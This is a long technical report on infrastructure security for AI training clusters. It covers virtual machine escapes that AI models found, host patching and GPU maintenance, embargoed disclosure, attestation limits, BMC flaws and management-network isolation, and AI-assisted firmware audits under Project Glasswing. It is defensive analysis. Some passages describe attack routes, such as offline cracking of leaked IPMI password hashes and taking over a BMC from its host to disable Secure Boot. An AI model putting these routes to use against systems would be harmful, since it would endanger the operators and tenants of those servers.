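In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor that providers use in production. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, which normally prevents programs from reading or writing outside their own data. Such languages allow exceptions for code that deals directly with hardware, and the flaw was in one of these exceptions. It let a malicious guest write outside the permitted area in the host process's memory, which made it easy to crash the host, but Mythos Preview couldn't produce a working escape. Anthropic didn't name the product because the flaw was still unpatched.

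Later results went further, with human help. On August 18, Vercel announced a $1 million challenge for researchers who could break out of its sandboxes. A team found a usable flaw within three days of starting, according to Yibelo's *PwnEscape*. People chose the questions and directed the work, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the source code. The flaw was in the host's network code, which handles packets from guests, so an audit of KVM alone would have missed it. The team read host memory in Vercel's live service but took control of a host only in lab tests, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026).

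The three days cover only the first discovery, not a complete exploit. Calif's *MAD Bugs* gives an example closer to patch diffing. Calif's researchers noticed that UTM, a program for running virtual machines on Macs, contained an older version of QEMU. They asked Claude to look for flaws fixed since that version and for new ones. After a handful of further prompts, Claude had written a working virtual machine escape. UTM isn't a cloud service, but cloud providers that maintain their own old copies of QEMU give attackers the same opportunity.

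### How providers update their hosts

| Method | What it can update | Ordinary virtual machines | Virtual machines with attached GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live migration, then a restart of the empty host | Anything, including firmware | Pause briefly | Usually can't migrate |
| In-place replacement | The hypervisor | Pause briefly | Keep running only if the GPU's state survives |
| Live patch | Selected functions in the host's kernel | Keep running | Keep running |
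| Scheduled restart | Anything, including firmware | Stop | Stop |

In live migration, the host copies a guest's memory to another server while the guest keeps running, then copies whatever changed in the meantime. When little is left, the host pauses the guest and sends the rest, and the guest resumes on the new server. Spare capacity limits how many hosts a provider can empty at once. Kutlay describes a system at Akamai that schedules these moves to keep customer disruption below a set limit and use only the capacity reserved for maintenance.

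DigitalOcean needed several of these methods in the summer of 2026. Lisko's *Patching at Fleet Scale, Twice* describes how the company live-patched most of its hosts against Januscape. Several hundred had older kernels, so the company moved guests off some of them, upgraded hosts and wrote a separate patch. It had covered all its hosts eight days after disclosure.

A live patch couldn't fix the second problem, an AMD processor flaw in a protection called Safe RET. DigitalOcean had to restart about 1,600 hosts in 12 regions after moving customers' virtual machines off them. A provider whose virtual machines had GPUs attached would probably have had to stop those machines instead.

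### Why attached GPUs usually have to stop

Providers normally give a guest direct control of its GPUs, because routing every request through the hypervisor would slow them down. The hypervisor then can't read all the state inside the GPU, such as unfinished calculations and queued work. It also can't easily track which parts of the guest's memory the GPU has changed, as live migration to another server requires. That server would need identical GPUs, and the network cards' open connections would have to move too.

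The amount of data is another obstacle. Eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs hold 640 GB of memory, which takes at least 51 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit link. Each GPU can overwrite its entire memory in less than a tenth of a second, so during training the memory would change faster than the link could copy it. The provider would have to pause the guest for most of the transfer.

Google therefore requires customers to let these virtual machines stop for maintenance, according to its GPU maintenance documentation. It gives one hour's notice, and more for some types, including the A3 series. Ordinary virtual machines get 60 seconds, according to *Handling GPU host maintenance events*, an earlier version of the page. An hour is plenty of time to save a checkpoint, but the customer must also copy anything it needs from the server's local disks, because the stop erases them.

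The frequency of these stops is a bigger problem than the notice. The earlier page listed maintenance about once a month, while the current one lists it about once every two weeks. If a run used 2,000 virtual machines, each stopping on its own schedule, about 143 would stop every day, or about one every ten minutes. No ordinary synchronous run could make much progress with stops that frequent. A developer renting at this scale needs the provider either to stop many machines together or to let the developer choose when they stop.

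Linux developers are developing a way to replace the host's kernel without shutting down its guests. Linux can already start a new kernel directly from the old one, skipping the server's firmware, but the new kernel normally treats all memory as free. Kexec HandOver, added in 2025, lets the old kernel mark memory that the new one must not overwrite. The newer Live Update Orchestrator lets a virtual machine monitor preserve its guests' memory this way, so the guests can pause and resume under the new kernel.

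An attached GPU is harder to preserve. The new kernel must not reset it and must keep the tables that control which memory it can reach, or data the GPU is still sending could end up in the wrong place. Developers were still working on this in early 2026. If it becomes reliable, a provider could patch the host beneath a training job with a pause of seconds. Firmware updates would still need a full restart.

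### Who hears about a flaw early

People who find a serious flaw often tell a limited group of companies under an embargo before publishing it. The Xen project, which develops another open-source hypervisor, has a list for these early notices that public cloud providers can apply to join. Linux distributors share a private list called linux-distros, and the finder of ITScape reported the flaw there. Processor makers also notify customers directly. AMD once told DigitalOcean about a flaw a few weeks before it became public and supplied new microcode, the processor's built-in low-level code. For Safe RET, advance notice let DigitalOcean finish all its restarts before the flaw became public.

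An AI developer that runs its own cluster generally doesn't qualify for these lists, since it neither distributes Linux nor hosts the public. Januscape shows the difference this can make. Its finder published a working exploit on July 6, 2026, when Google was already installing live patches. Google paid a $250,000 reward for the flaw, according to *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*, so it had probably known about it for some time.

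Operators of Talos Linux, a system for running Kubernetes, had no patched version that day. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) says their only option was to switch off nested virtualization, which some setups couldn't do. Companies that ran their own hosts on Amazon Linux waited at least two weeks for a fixed kernel, and AWS's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026) lists two kernel versions as still without a fix after that. The hosting company Nexcess finished patching a month after the exploit appeared, according to its *Januscape Vulnerability (CVE-2026-53359)* (2026), and some of its systems needed a restart.

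| Organization | Step | Date in 2026 | Days after the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Was installing live patches | July 6 | 0 |
| DigitalOcean | Finished patching its hosts | About July 14 | 8 |
| AWS | Released fixed kernels for Amazon Linux | July 20–27 | 14–21 |
| Nexcess | Finished patching its hosts | August 6 | 31 |

The AWS row shows when customers could get the fix, not when AWS patched its cloud. Customers then needed more time to roll it out themselves. Google was also fast with Zapscape, saying on August 7 that it had patched all its affected hosts, one day after a public exploit appeared.

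The same gap appeared in November. DigitalOcean had patched its hosts against CVE-2026-99312 by November 19, the day after the researchers published their analysis. Debian's stable releases still had no fix on November 21, according to KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312*. The researchers hadn't released exploit code, but attackers could work from their detailed analysis.

Lists stay small because every additional member could leak the flaw, but a small list doesn't always keep a flaw secret. DirtyFrag, a pair of Linux flaws, became public in May 2026 before distributors had kernels ready, because an independent researcher published details without coordinating with them, according to Akamai's *"DirtyFrag" (CVE-2026-43500, CVE-2026-43284) Mitigations*. PwnEscape had no fixed list of members; Vercel itself identified other affected providers and warned them. Some hosting companies were only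 starting to restart their servers on October 19, according to Guyot's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* (2026).

Membership also doesn't help when a provider depends on another company's hypervisor. In late July 2026, Google Cloud was still installing Broadcom's patches for several critical VMware flaws that had no known workaround, and could only advise customers to watch for unusual activity.

### What a tenant can find out

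A tenant usually learns from its provider's announcement that a flaw has been patched. Some announcements are quite informative. AWS (2026), for example, published patching timelines for each affected service during the DirtyFrag response. Google said in its Januscape bulletin that a rollout was under way, but not when the last host would be patched, so a customer couldn't tell whether its own machines were still vulnerable.

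Announcements can also come long after the fix. In October 2026, Google Cloud disclosed a flaw in its virtual-machine service that let users copy disk data without permission. Google had patched it 56 days earlier, on August 31. For a flaw in another service, the gap was 103 days. Customers had nothing to install, and the delay keeps attackers from learning about a flaw while it is open. But a customer whose disks held model weights would have wanted to check its access records in September. The bulletin also doesn't give the date the disks first became vulnerable.

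Attestation gives tenants some independent evidence. A security chip or processor measures the software that starts on a machine and signs the result, which the tenant compares with the expected values. Confidential virtual machines combine this with encrypted memory, so the hypervisor can't read the guest's data. AMD's signed reports include the versions of its security firmware and microcode, so a tenant can check for certain AMD fixes without trusting the provider. NVIDIA's recent GPUs can produce similar reports about their firmware.

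These attestation reports don't include the hypervisor's version, because confidential computing is designed to protect a guest even from a malicious hypervisor. A measurement of the host's startup would miss a live patch installed later, so a tenant couldn't use attestation to confirm that Google had patched its host against Januscape. Encrypted memory would still limit what an attacker could read after an escape.

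Attestation also relies on firmware that needs patches. In April and May 2026, Google disclosed three flaws in AMD's firmware that could let a malicious hypervisor interfere with confidential virtual machines. One allowed the hypervisor to run code on AMD's security processor, which signs the attestation reports. A separate flaw affected every published version of the reference code for TPM 2.0, a standard for chips that store startup measurements. Google Cloud planned to fix this flaw in its normal maintenance windows, so tenants that relied on TPM 2.0 again had to wait for the provider.

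A contract can cover what attestation leaves out. The developer can ask for deadlines and installation dates for fixes, advance agreement on when GPU machines will stop, and hosts that no other customer uses, with nested virtualization off. Independent auditors can check whether the provider follows its patching rules, though they typically examine a sample of past records rather than a particular server's current state.

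Patch deadlines work best when someone can enforce them. On July 7, EGI SVG's *Linux kernel “Januscape” vulnerability* (2026), a notice to research-computing centres, required every site to patch or mitigate the flaw, or disable the affected service, by July 15. Sites that didn't act risked suspension from the federation. An AI developer has less leverage over its cloud provider, because moving a large training run to another cloud could take far longer than waiting for the patch.

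For KVM flaws, renting from a provider with its own kernel engineers seems safer than running a hypervisor on bare machines. The Nexcess case shows that not every provider offers this advantage, and the public timelines contain little information about clouds that specialize in GPUs. Before signing, a developer could ask each provider when it patched its first and last hosts against Januscape, and whether any GPU customers had to stop their workloads.

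## Isolating the management network

An operator waiting for new BMC firmware can still limit who can reach the BMCs. BMCs are better suited to isolation than most parts of a cluster, because training jobs don't need them and only a few people and programs have a reason to connect.

### What a BMC can do to its server

Someone logged in to a BMC has almost as much control as someone standing in front of the server. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) says one login gives access to the screen, keyboard, mouse, power switch, serial console and firmware updates. The BMC can also present a file to the server as a USB drive, so an administrator can reinstall the operating system remotely. The BMC starts as soon as the server has mains power, before the server's own firmware runs.

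Administrators can use a BMC through a web page, but software that manages thousands of servers normally uses one of two standard interfaces. The older one is IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface), whose version 2.0 dates from 2004. Its successor, Redfish, works over ordinary encrypted web connections. Many BMCs support both.

Some BMCs can also read and write a running server's memory without the operating system detecting it. In 2019, researchers used iLO 4, an older HPE BMC, to read encryption keys from a locked server. Moore found memory access harder on BMC chips from ASPEED, where an IOMMU can restrict it.

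### From BMC to host in NVIDIA's tests

NVIDIA researchers studied AMI's BMC firmware and found several ways into the BMC. Its response time revealed which user names were valid, and it stored encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypt them. A memory-corruption flaw let an attacker run code during a login attempt, before the BMC checked the password. This exploit wasn't difficult to write because the firmware lacked standard defences, such as loading code at unpredictable addresses.

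The researchers reached the host's command line by using the BMC's remote console to change how the server started. Secure Boot was off on that server, but it would have been a weak obstacle because the BMC could write to the chip that stores the UEFI settings. The researchers used this access to switch Secure Boot off. A UEFI password protects the settings menu but would probably not stop such direct writes.

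An intruder who changes the start-up settings also has to restart the server. In a training cluster this would stop the run, but large runs stop several times a day, so the operator might attribute the interruption to a hardware fault.

### The *Lights Out* findings

HD Moore's team at runZero, the network inventory company he founded, confirmed 123 flaws in BMCs and similar devices, nine of them critical. AI models did much of the analysis. Most of the flaws require a login, but four sequences of flaws, on three vendors' firmware, give an attacker with no account full administrator rights.

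runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu as affected. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) adds Avocent, Huawei and Lenovo. Moore's results also cover NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| State confusion during login | The BMC loses track of how far a login has progressed and accepts an incomplete one |
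| Validation chosen by the sender | The sender of a message decides whether the BMC checks its signature and encryption |
| Command injection | The BMC runs part of an input as a command |
| Hard-coded keys and passwords | Many devices contain the same secret |
| Length errors | A miscalculated size lets a message overwrite memory |
| Denial of service | The BMC crashes or stops responding |
| Injection in newer interfaces | Redfish or the web page passes an input to a database or a command |

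Apart from length errors, most of these classes need little or no adapting between firmware builds.

The team also counted BMCs on the public internet and inside company networks. Early reports, such as TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, gave about 86,000 and 120,000, while Moore's slides give 83,659 and 130,430. TechSpot reported that 54% of the exposed BMCs had a critical flaw, but the slides list 28,532 critical-risk hosts, which would be at most about 35% of them.

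On September 15, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post on runZero's blog, gave more detail on OpenBMC, disclosing critical flaws in its IPMI code that let an attacker bypass the login and gain higher privileges. The slides for a second talk by Moore, also called *Lights Out*, list two such flaws in OpenBMC. In one, the BMC can reassign an open session to a different user. In the other, it can check a login against a default key instead of the user's password.

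News reports named OpenBMC as affected on August 6. For the next 40 days, operators knew something was wrong with their BMCs but had few details to act on. runZero advised restricting access to unpatched devices. The flaws matter for AI clusters because NVIDIA's GB200 racks contain many copies of OpenBMC. However, a copy that doesn't accept IPMI from the network should be out of reach of these attacks.

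### Weaknesses that no patch removes

Some of IPMI's weaknesses are part of the standard. When someone starts to log in under IPMI 2.0, the BMC sends them a value calculated from the account's password before they have proved they know it. An attacker can record that value and test password guesses against it on another computer, so wrong guesses don't lock the account or show up as failed logins on the BMC.

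The researcher Dan Farmer published this flaw (CVE-2013-4786) in 2013. A BMC that follows the standard has to send the value. In Eclypsium's podcast *BTS #80*, Chase Snyder calls the flaw "kind of unfixable" and says the remedy is to disable IPMI.

In July 2026, the security company Lava found 36,872 IPMI interfaces on the public internet, 24,650 of which disclosed a password hash before login (The Hacker News, *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login*, 2026). *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some belong to AI data centres. Moore's count is similar, at 24,129. TechSpot's figure of 75,000 is much higher, but the two independent scans are more convincing.

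The severity of this weakness depends on the password. HPE shipped some BMCs with a random eight-digit password, which allows only 100 million possibilities. Moore estimates that one GPU can try them all in seconds. The team found 694 HPE servers at 84 organizations that still used the factory password. Of these, 269 had the last firmware HPE released for iLO 4, so a report on missing patches would have listed them as up to date.

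A random password of 16 letters and digits has 62¹⁶ possibilities, or about 5 × 10²⁸. At an assumed ten billion guesses a second, an attacker would need 75 billion years on average to find it. An operator that has to keep IPMI can therefore make the leaked value nearly useless by using such a password, without waiting for a patch.

The standard also creates a problem that a strong password doesn't solve. The BMC needs the password itself to calculate the value, so it must store the password in recoverable form. An intruder who controls one BMC can probably recover its passwords, and if all the BMCs share a password, the intruder can log in to all of them.

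Two other old weaknesses are only settings. One lets a BMC accept a session without checking a password, and the other lets it accept an empty user name. Moore found 697 internet-connected devices with the first and 7,614 with the second.

### A sound design

US agencies have warned about BMCs since 2013. According to Moore's timeline, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued their current guidance on hardening them in June 2023, the same month a directive gave federal agencies 14 days to take exposed management interfaces off the internet. A newer CISA directive, BOD 26-04, introduces three-day remediation deadlines, according to runZero. Most server makers took more than a month to fix the MegaRAC login bypass, so an operator with three days could probably only isolate a BMC.

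Taking BMCs off the internet does not fully protect them. Sarvepalli recommends a dedicated internal network for them, and the safest version has its own switches. A cluster of 2,000 servers would need 42 switches with 48 ports each, which cost little compared with the GPUs. A virtual network (VLAN) is cheaper because it separates management traffic from other traffic on the same switches, but one wrong setting or a flaw in the switch's software could connect the two.

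Production servers should have no route to the management network, and BMCs should have no route to the internet. A firewall at the edge of the management network should block every connection that the operator hasn't explicitly allowed. The management network also has to work when the production network is down, because administrators need it most then.

People should enter the management network through one hardened machine, often called a jump host or bastion. It should require a second factor, such as a hardware key, and let each administrator reach only the servers they look after. This check has to be independent of the BMC's own login, which may fail. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* describes a 2026 flaw, scored 9.8, that lets anyone who can reach the interface change the administrator's password. Certificate checks can fail too. With the OpenBMC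 certificate flaw, a certificate issued for the whole of ".com" would give access to any BMC whose name ends in ".com", according to binreaper (2026).

BMCs almost never need to communicate with each other, so the switches should block traffic between them. Otherwise an intruder who controls one of 2,000 BMCs can attack the other 1,999 directly. Moore recommends a separate VLAN for each device where possible. A switched network supports only 4,094 VLANs, so a larger cluster can use port isolation, a switch feature that lets each port exchange traffic only with the uplink.

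Moore's first recommendation is to disable IPMI over the network and use only Redfish. Cisco told the CERT Coordination Center that its UCS servers come with IPMI over the network disabled and that customers should leave it that way. An operator whose tools still rely on IPMI has to convert them first. Disabling IPMI removes many flaws, but Redfish has flaws too. The MegaRAC login bypass was in a Redfish interface, and Moore lists five flaws in Redfish and web interfaces, one of which can be exploited without logging in. The operator therefore still needs the rest of the design.

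Each BMC should have its own long random password, and preferably its own user name, since an attacker needs a valid name to obtain the value that IPMI leaks. A password vault has to store these thousands of credentials and supply them to authorized people and programs, which makes the vault itself a target.

NVIDIA advises operators to watch for changes in firmware, settings and login behaviour. The switches and the firewall should also keep records, because an attacker who guesses passwords offline leaves no failed logins in the BMC logs, and one who controls the BMC may be able to alter them. On a well-designed management network, nearly all legitimate traffic involves the jump host or a few management servers, so operators should immediately investigate a connection attempt from anywhere else.

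### Where isolation fails

A BMC can connect through its own network port or share one with the server (Rapid7, 2013). A shared port has one cable and one switch port, so the BMC falls under network rules written for the server. The network diagram may show a separate management network even though the wiring doesn't provide one. A dedicated port solves this only as long as the BMC stays set to use it. On Dell, Lenovo and Cisco machines, a BMC administrator can switch to the shared port with one command, and on Huawei machines a lower-level account is enough.

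The most serious gap for an AI cluster is the path from a host to its own BMC, because it doesn't involve the management network. The server and its BMC are on the same motherboard, joined by several internal connections, including a command channel that requires no password. OpenBMC treats anyone using this channel as an administrator, so a program with administrator rights on the host can create a BMC account or replace a password. HPE's BMCs have a similar channel that logs the host in automatically.

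An attacker who escapes from a container, or uses a GPU driver flaw to become administrator, on any server in the cluster could therefore take over that server's BMC and use its network connection to reach the management network from the inside. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* describes a similar route through the server's internal PCIe bus, which Moore's team used to get past network segmentation. Eclypsium found earlier MegaRAC flaws that an attacker could exploit either through Redfish or from a compromised host.

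Cloud companies that rent out bare machines disable the command channel, according to Moore, since a tenant is an administrator on the host by design. AI developers can do the same on their own servers, but then they can't manage the BMC from the operating system, which some monitoring and update tools need to do. Moore also suggests preventing Linux from loading the drivers for these channels, but an intruder with administrator rights could usually undo that, so it's better to disable the channel in the BMC itself.

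Other internal connections are part of the hardware. Four of them, enabled by default on older ASPEED chips, let the host read and write the BMC's memory. Firmware can switch these off, but affected products continued to ship for years after researchers published the problem in 2019. Operators can't assume that every such path is closed, so blocking traffic between BMCs is essential to confine an intruder to the BMC of a server they already control.

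**Provisioning servers.** A provisioning server needs access to both the BMCs and the production network, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need to get past the firewall. The hard-coded credential in NVIDIA's Infrastructure Controller is an example of this risk. Sometimes an attacker needs only an ordinary account. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, an open-source provisioning system, that let a user with permission to deploy a server send raw commands to its BMC. Operators can limit the damage by running the part that communicates with BMCs on a separate machine that accepts only a short list of requests, such as "restart server 112".

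**Administrators' laptops.** A technician who plugs a laptop into a management switch during a repair may still be connected to the office network by Wi-Fi. Malware on the laptop can then reach the BMCs without passing through the jump host. The operator can set switches to refuse unknown devices and keep a few laptops that connect only to the management network. An intruder on a remote administrator's computer can also wait until the administrator logs in to the jump host, then use the open session.

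**Management software.** Programs that monitor or configure BMCs store the BMCs' passwords and are allowed to connect to them. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-0980* describes a flaw in the BMC component of Satellite, a product for managing servers. A user who could add or edit server entries might be able to run code on the Satellite machine. Red Hat rates the flaw as moderate because the component has to be enabled and configured in a particular way. Where it is, an attacker could gain access to every BMC that Satellite manages.

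These gaps are easy to miss on a diagram, so operators should test from the positions an intruder might hold. From an ordinary training server, they can try to reach its own BMC and then its neighbour's. They can also connect a test machine to a BMC's switch port and check that it reaches only what the BMC should. Moore has released the team's open-source scanner, OOBscan, which has 116 checks. Attackers can use it too, which is another reason for operators to run it first. They should repeat the tests after each delivery of servers, because one machine with a shared port can undo the separation.

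### How much time isolation buys

None of these sources measures how long isolated BMCs stay safe compared with BMCs that aren't isolated. A direct test would need records of break-ins at many organizations and reliable descriptions of their networks.

The closest evidence is Moore's comparison of devices on the internet with devices inside companies. An attacker without a credential could exploit 29.2% of the devices inside companies and about 29% of those on the internet (28,785 of about 97,600), excluding decoys that researchers and security companies had set up. Moore's team left the decoys in the internet total, where they made up 22% of the hosts, and this lowered the internet figure to 22.9%.

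The groups differ more if we count only flaws that were known before Moore's research. Attackers could exploit these flaws in 8.3% of the internal devices, but in only about 2.5% of the real devices on the internet. Of the 694 HPE servers with factory passwords, only six were on the public internet. Companies may take less care of BMCs that they consider protected. Moore attributes the difference to survivor bias, since the weakest devices on the internet may already have disappeared.

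These figures show that being inside a company network doesn't make a BMC any less vulnerable once an attacker can reach it. They don't measure how well strict isolation works, because runZero's scanner could reach the internal devices it counted, and the slides don't report how many were on a separate management network.

Isolating the management network doesn't shorten the exposure window, but it means an attacker must first get into that network. Suppose that intruders get into an operator's management network once every five years on average, at random times. If a fix takes 53 days to release and install, the chance of an intrusion in that time is 1 − e^(−53/1826), or about 3%. But if new flaws keep appearing, so that the BMCs always have at least one exploitable flaw, the chance over a whole year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. Isolation therefore protects well while a single patch is late,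 but much less well if the operator stops patching.

How long an operator can delay a BMC patch depends on how well it has isolated its BMCs. If BMCs can reach each other and hosts can command their own BMCs, one compromised training server can expose the whole fleet, so fixing a BMC login bypass is about as urgent as fixing a flaw in the GPU driver. If the operator has blocked both routes and tested that they are blocked, the fix can reasonably wait for the next planned rollout. There is little reason to wait longer, because a BMC can usually restart with new firmware while its server keeps training.

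## Auditing closed vendor code with AI models

Isolating a device limits the damage a flaw can do, but somebody still has to find the flaw before the vendor can fix it. An AI developer can use AI models to search its vendors' firmware for flaws, even without the source code. The developer can't sign a corrected version, so it has to report each flaw to the vendor and keep it secret until a fix arrives.

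### From a firmware file to a confirmed flaw

An auditor first needs a copy of the firmware. Server makers usually offer update files for download, and the owner of a server can often copy the firmware from its memory chip. A BMC update file typically contains a compressed Linux system, and a UEFI image contains hundreds of small drivers. Standard tools unpack the common formats, and a model can write a tool for an unusual one.

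Encryption can block an audit of closed vendor code. No model can guess a modern encryption key, so the auditor must either extract the decrypted code from a running device, which well-designed chips prevent, or ask the vendor for it. BMC firmware is often easier to audit because some of it, such as AMI's MegaRAC, isn't encrypted.

The unpacked programs consist of machine instructions. A decompiler translates them into something like the programming language C, but the original names and comments are usually gone. A routine originally named "check_password" may appear as "function_4172". Models can often work out what such a routine does from its instructions and the routines that use it.

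Carlini and colleagues had Claude Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code for entire closed programs. They gave the model the reconstruction and the original file, and asked it to find flaws and confirm them against the original where appropriate. This step matters because a reconstruction can omit a safety check that the real program contains. In their open-source audits, the model first ranked files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and a final run judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

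Confirming a flaw is harder without source code. An auditor with the source can rebuild a program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. When Anthropic's researchers sent Mozilla 112 Firefox flaws that an earlier model had found, all 112 were real. An auditor with only the compiled file can't rebuild the program with AddressSanitizer and has to use slower or less precise methods.

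The auditor also needs somewhere to run the firmware. Many BMC programs run in an emulator, but a program that expects a particular sensor or chip may stop if that part is missing. A model can write code to simulate the part, but a flaw found this way may not exist on the real device. When a test needs the actual hardware, AI developers have an advantage over most outside researchers because they can set aside a few of their own servers.

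| Stage | What a model can do | What can stop the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacking | Write tools for unusual formats | Encryption |
| Recovering code | Suggest names and reconstruct source code | Errors in the reconstruction |
| Proposing flaws | Read every program and rank the riskiest | Too many false alarms |
| Confirming flaws | Write test inputs and stand-ins for missing parts | Missing hardware, or flaws that don't cause a crash |
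| Reporting | Draft a report and suggest a fix | A vendor without time to check it |

### Results with and without source code

Besides the smartphone flaws, Mythos Preview found ways to crash servers remotely and to gain higher privileges on desktop operating systems, all in closed-source software. Carlini and colleagues give no totals for these programs. In April 2026 none of the flaws had a public fix, so outsiders couldn't check the results.

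Human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level of it in 98%. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie, objects that these figures don't show how often the model's unfiltered output is wrong. The essay also predicts that the model will do worst on software unlike its training data, such as older embedded systems. Server firmware only partly fits this description, because much UEFI and BMC code comes from public projects that are probably in a model's training data.

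The best evidence for server firmware is runZero's BMC research, in which experienced researchers directed the AI models. This is consistent with the essay's argument that a model can succeed in an unfamiliar field when a specialist guides it.

Most other published results rely on source code. In 2025, Microsoft used its Security Copilot assistant to examine bootloaders, the programs that firmware starts to load the operating system. The assistant suggested which parts of the GRUB2 bootloader were most likely to have flaws, and Microsoft's team chose to examine the code that reads file systems. The team then asked the assistant for the five most pressing problems in the code for one file system. Three were false alarms, one was real but not exploitable, and one was a serious error in calculating a size.

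The team then searched for the same mistake elsewhere in GRUB2 and in two other bootloaders that share code with it. This search, together with conventional testing tools and manual work, produced 20 CVEs. Microsoft estimates that the assistant saved about a week. Searching for related mistakes is also useful for firmware, because server makers reuse much of the same code.

Google's firmware team also had public source code when its Gemini-based system found the network-boot flaw in EDK II. OpenAI's similar system, Aardvark, introduced in October 2025, reads a company's code repository, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes patches. On the academic benchmark CyberGym, models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The benchmark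 doesn't measure how well models audit encrypted or unfamiliar firmware.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use its Mythos Preview model before similar models became widely available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, AWS, Google and Microsoft among the launch partners, all of which supply products or services that AI clusters can depend on. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. None of the named partners specializes in server firmware, as AMI and Insyde do, though some of the other organizations might.

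A vendor that audits its own products avoids most of the obstacles that a customer faces, because it has the source code and test hardware and can sign a fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports early results from Anthropic and about 50 partners, who had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

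By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic verified another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. The partners' total comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

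This total doesn't show how many of the flaws were in firmware or how many the partners fixed. AI audits may have contributed to the jump in NVIDIA's driver fixes between May and September 2026, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

The open-source results are easier to follow, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of them. These are the counts for November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
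| Candidates from Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review. At least 28,000 other candidate flaws had received no outside review and had not gone to a maintainer.

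Some of the flaws affect software that AI clusters use. A flaw in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, lets a guest write outside its permitted area in the host's memory. Another in runc, which starts containers, lets a malicious container image write to the host's files.

### How reliable the counts are

Of the findings that the outside firms reviewed, 94% were confirmed, which partly answers the complaint about false alarms. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Severity is less certain. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% as high or critical.

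VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, is more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, compared with 629 on the dashboard. By either count, maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws.

VulnCheck also noticed that entries marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. A duplicate there is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the increase is evidence of poor sorting, and we can infer little from it about how often others find the same flaws. VulnCheck instead takes it as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

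Anthropic's evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is stronger. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how the company's OSS Scanner sends unreviewed AI reports to open-source projects that ask for them. Curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They accepted six (24%) as low-severity flaws and decided the other 19 weren't vulnerabilities. One project can't establish a general rate, but the result shows how much checking a vendor may have to do if customers send it unreviewed AI reports.

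Two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic have been exploited, or 0.45%. VulnCheck considers this evidence against the claim that the flaws are dangerous, but two cases are too few to support either side. The share is also higher than the 0.23% of all flaws disclosed in 2026 on which Google's group saw attacks.

### Whether AI developers audit their suppliers

Frontier developers have described audits of their own code much more clearly than audits of their suppliers' firmware. Anthropic says it uses Claude to review its own code, and in May it committed to scanning every open-source package it adopts in future. OpenAI has run Aardvark on its internal code. None of this work covers the closed firmware in rented or purchased servers.

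Human reviewers on Google's security teams examined the firmware of AMD's security processor in 2022 and Intel's confidential-computing module in 2023, with both vendors' cooperation. The EDK II discovery shows that Google now uses AI models on firmware too, although that code was open source.

In its launch announcement for Glasswing, Anthropic said it expected partners to use Mythos Preview for "black box testing of binaries", which means testing compiled programs without their source code. Anthropic hasn't published an audit of a supplier's server firmware. Giving the model to NVIDIA and Broadcom may do more good than auditing their products from outside, because the two companies can fix the flaws they find.

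A customer has a better reason to check new releases. Supermicro's second BMC fix, for example, undid part of the first on one board. An AI developer with both firmware files could ask a model to compare them and test whether the original attack still fails. This defensive use of patch diffing requires much less work than a full audit, and it could have warned operators that installing the release wouldn't protect them.

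### Licences, copyright and access to models

Vendors' licences often forbid reverse engineering, including decompiling. A customer that does it anyway may breach its contract, even if copyright law allows the work. US copyright law also prohibits bypassing technical protection such as encryption. The Librarian of Congress has granted an exemption for good-faith security research and reconsiders it every three years, but the exemption doesn't cancel a contract or require the vendor to hand over a key.

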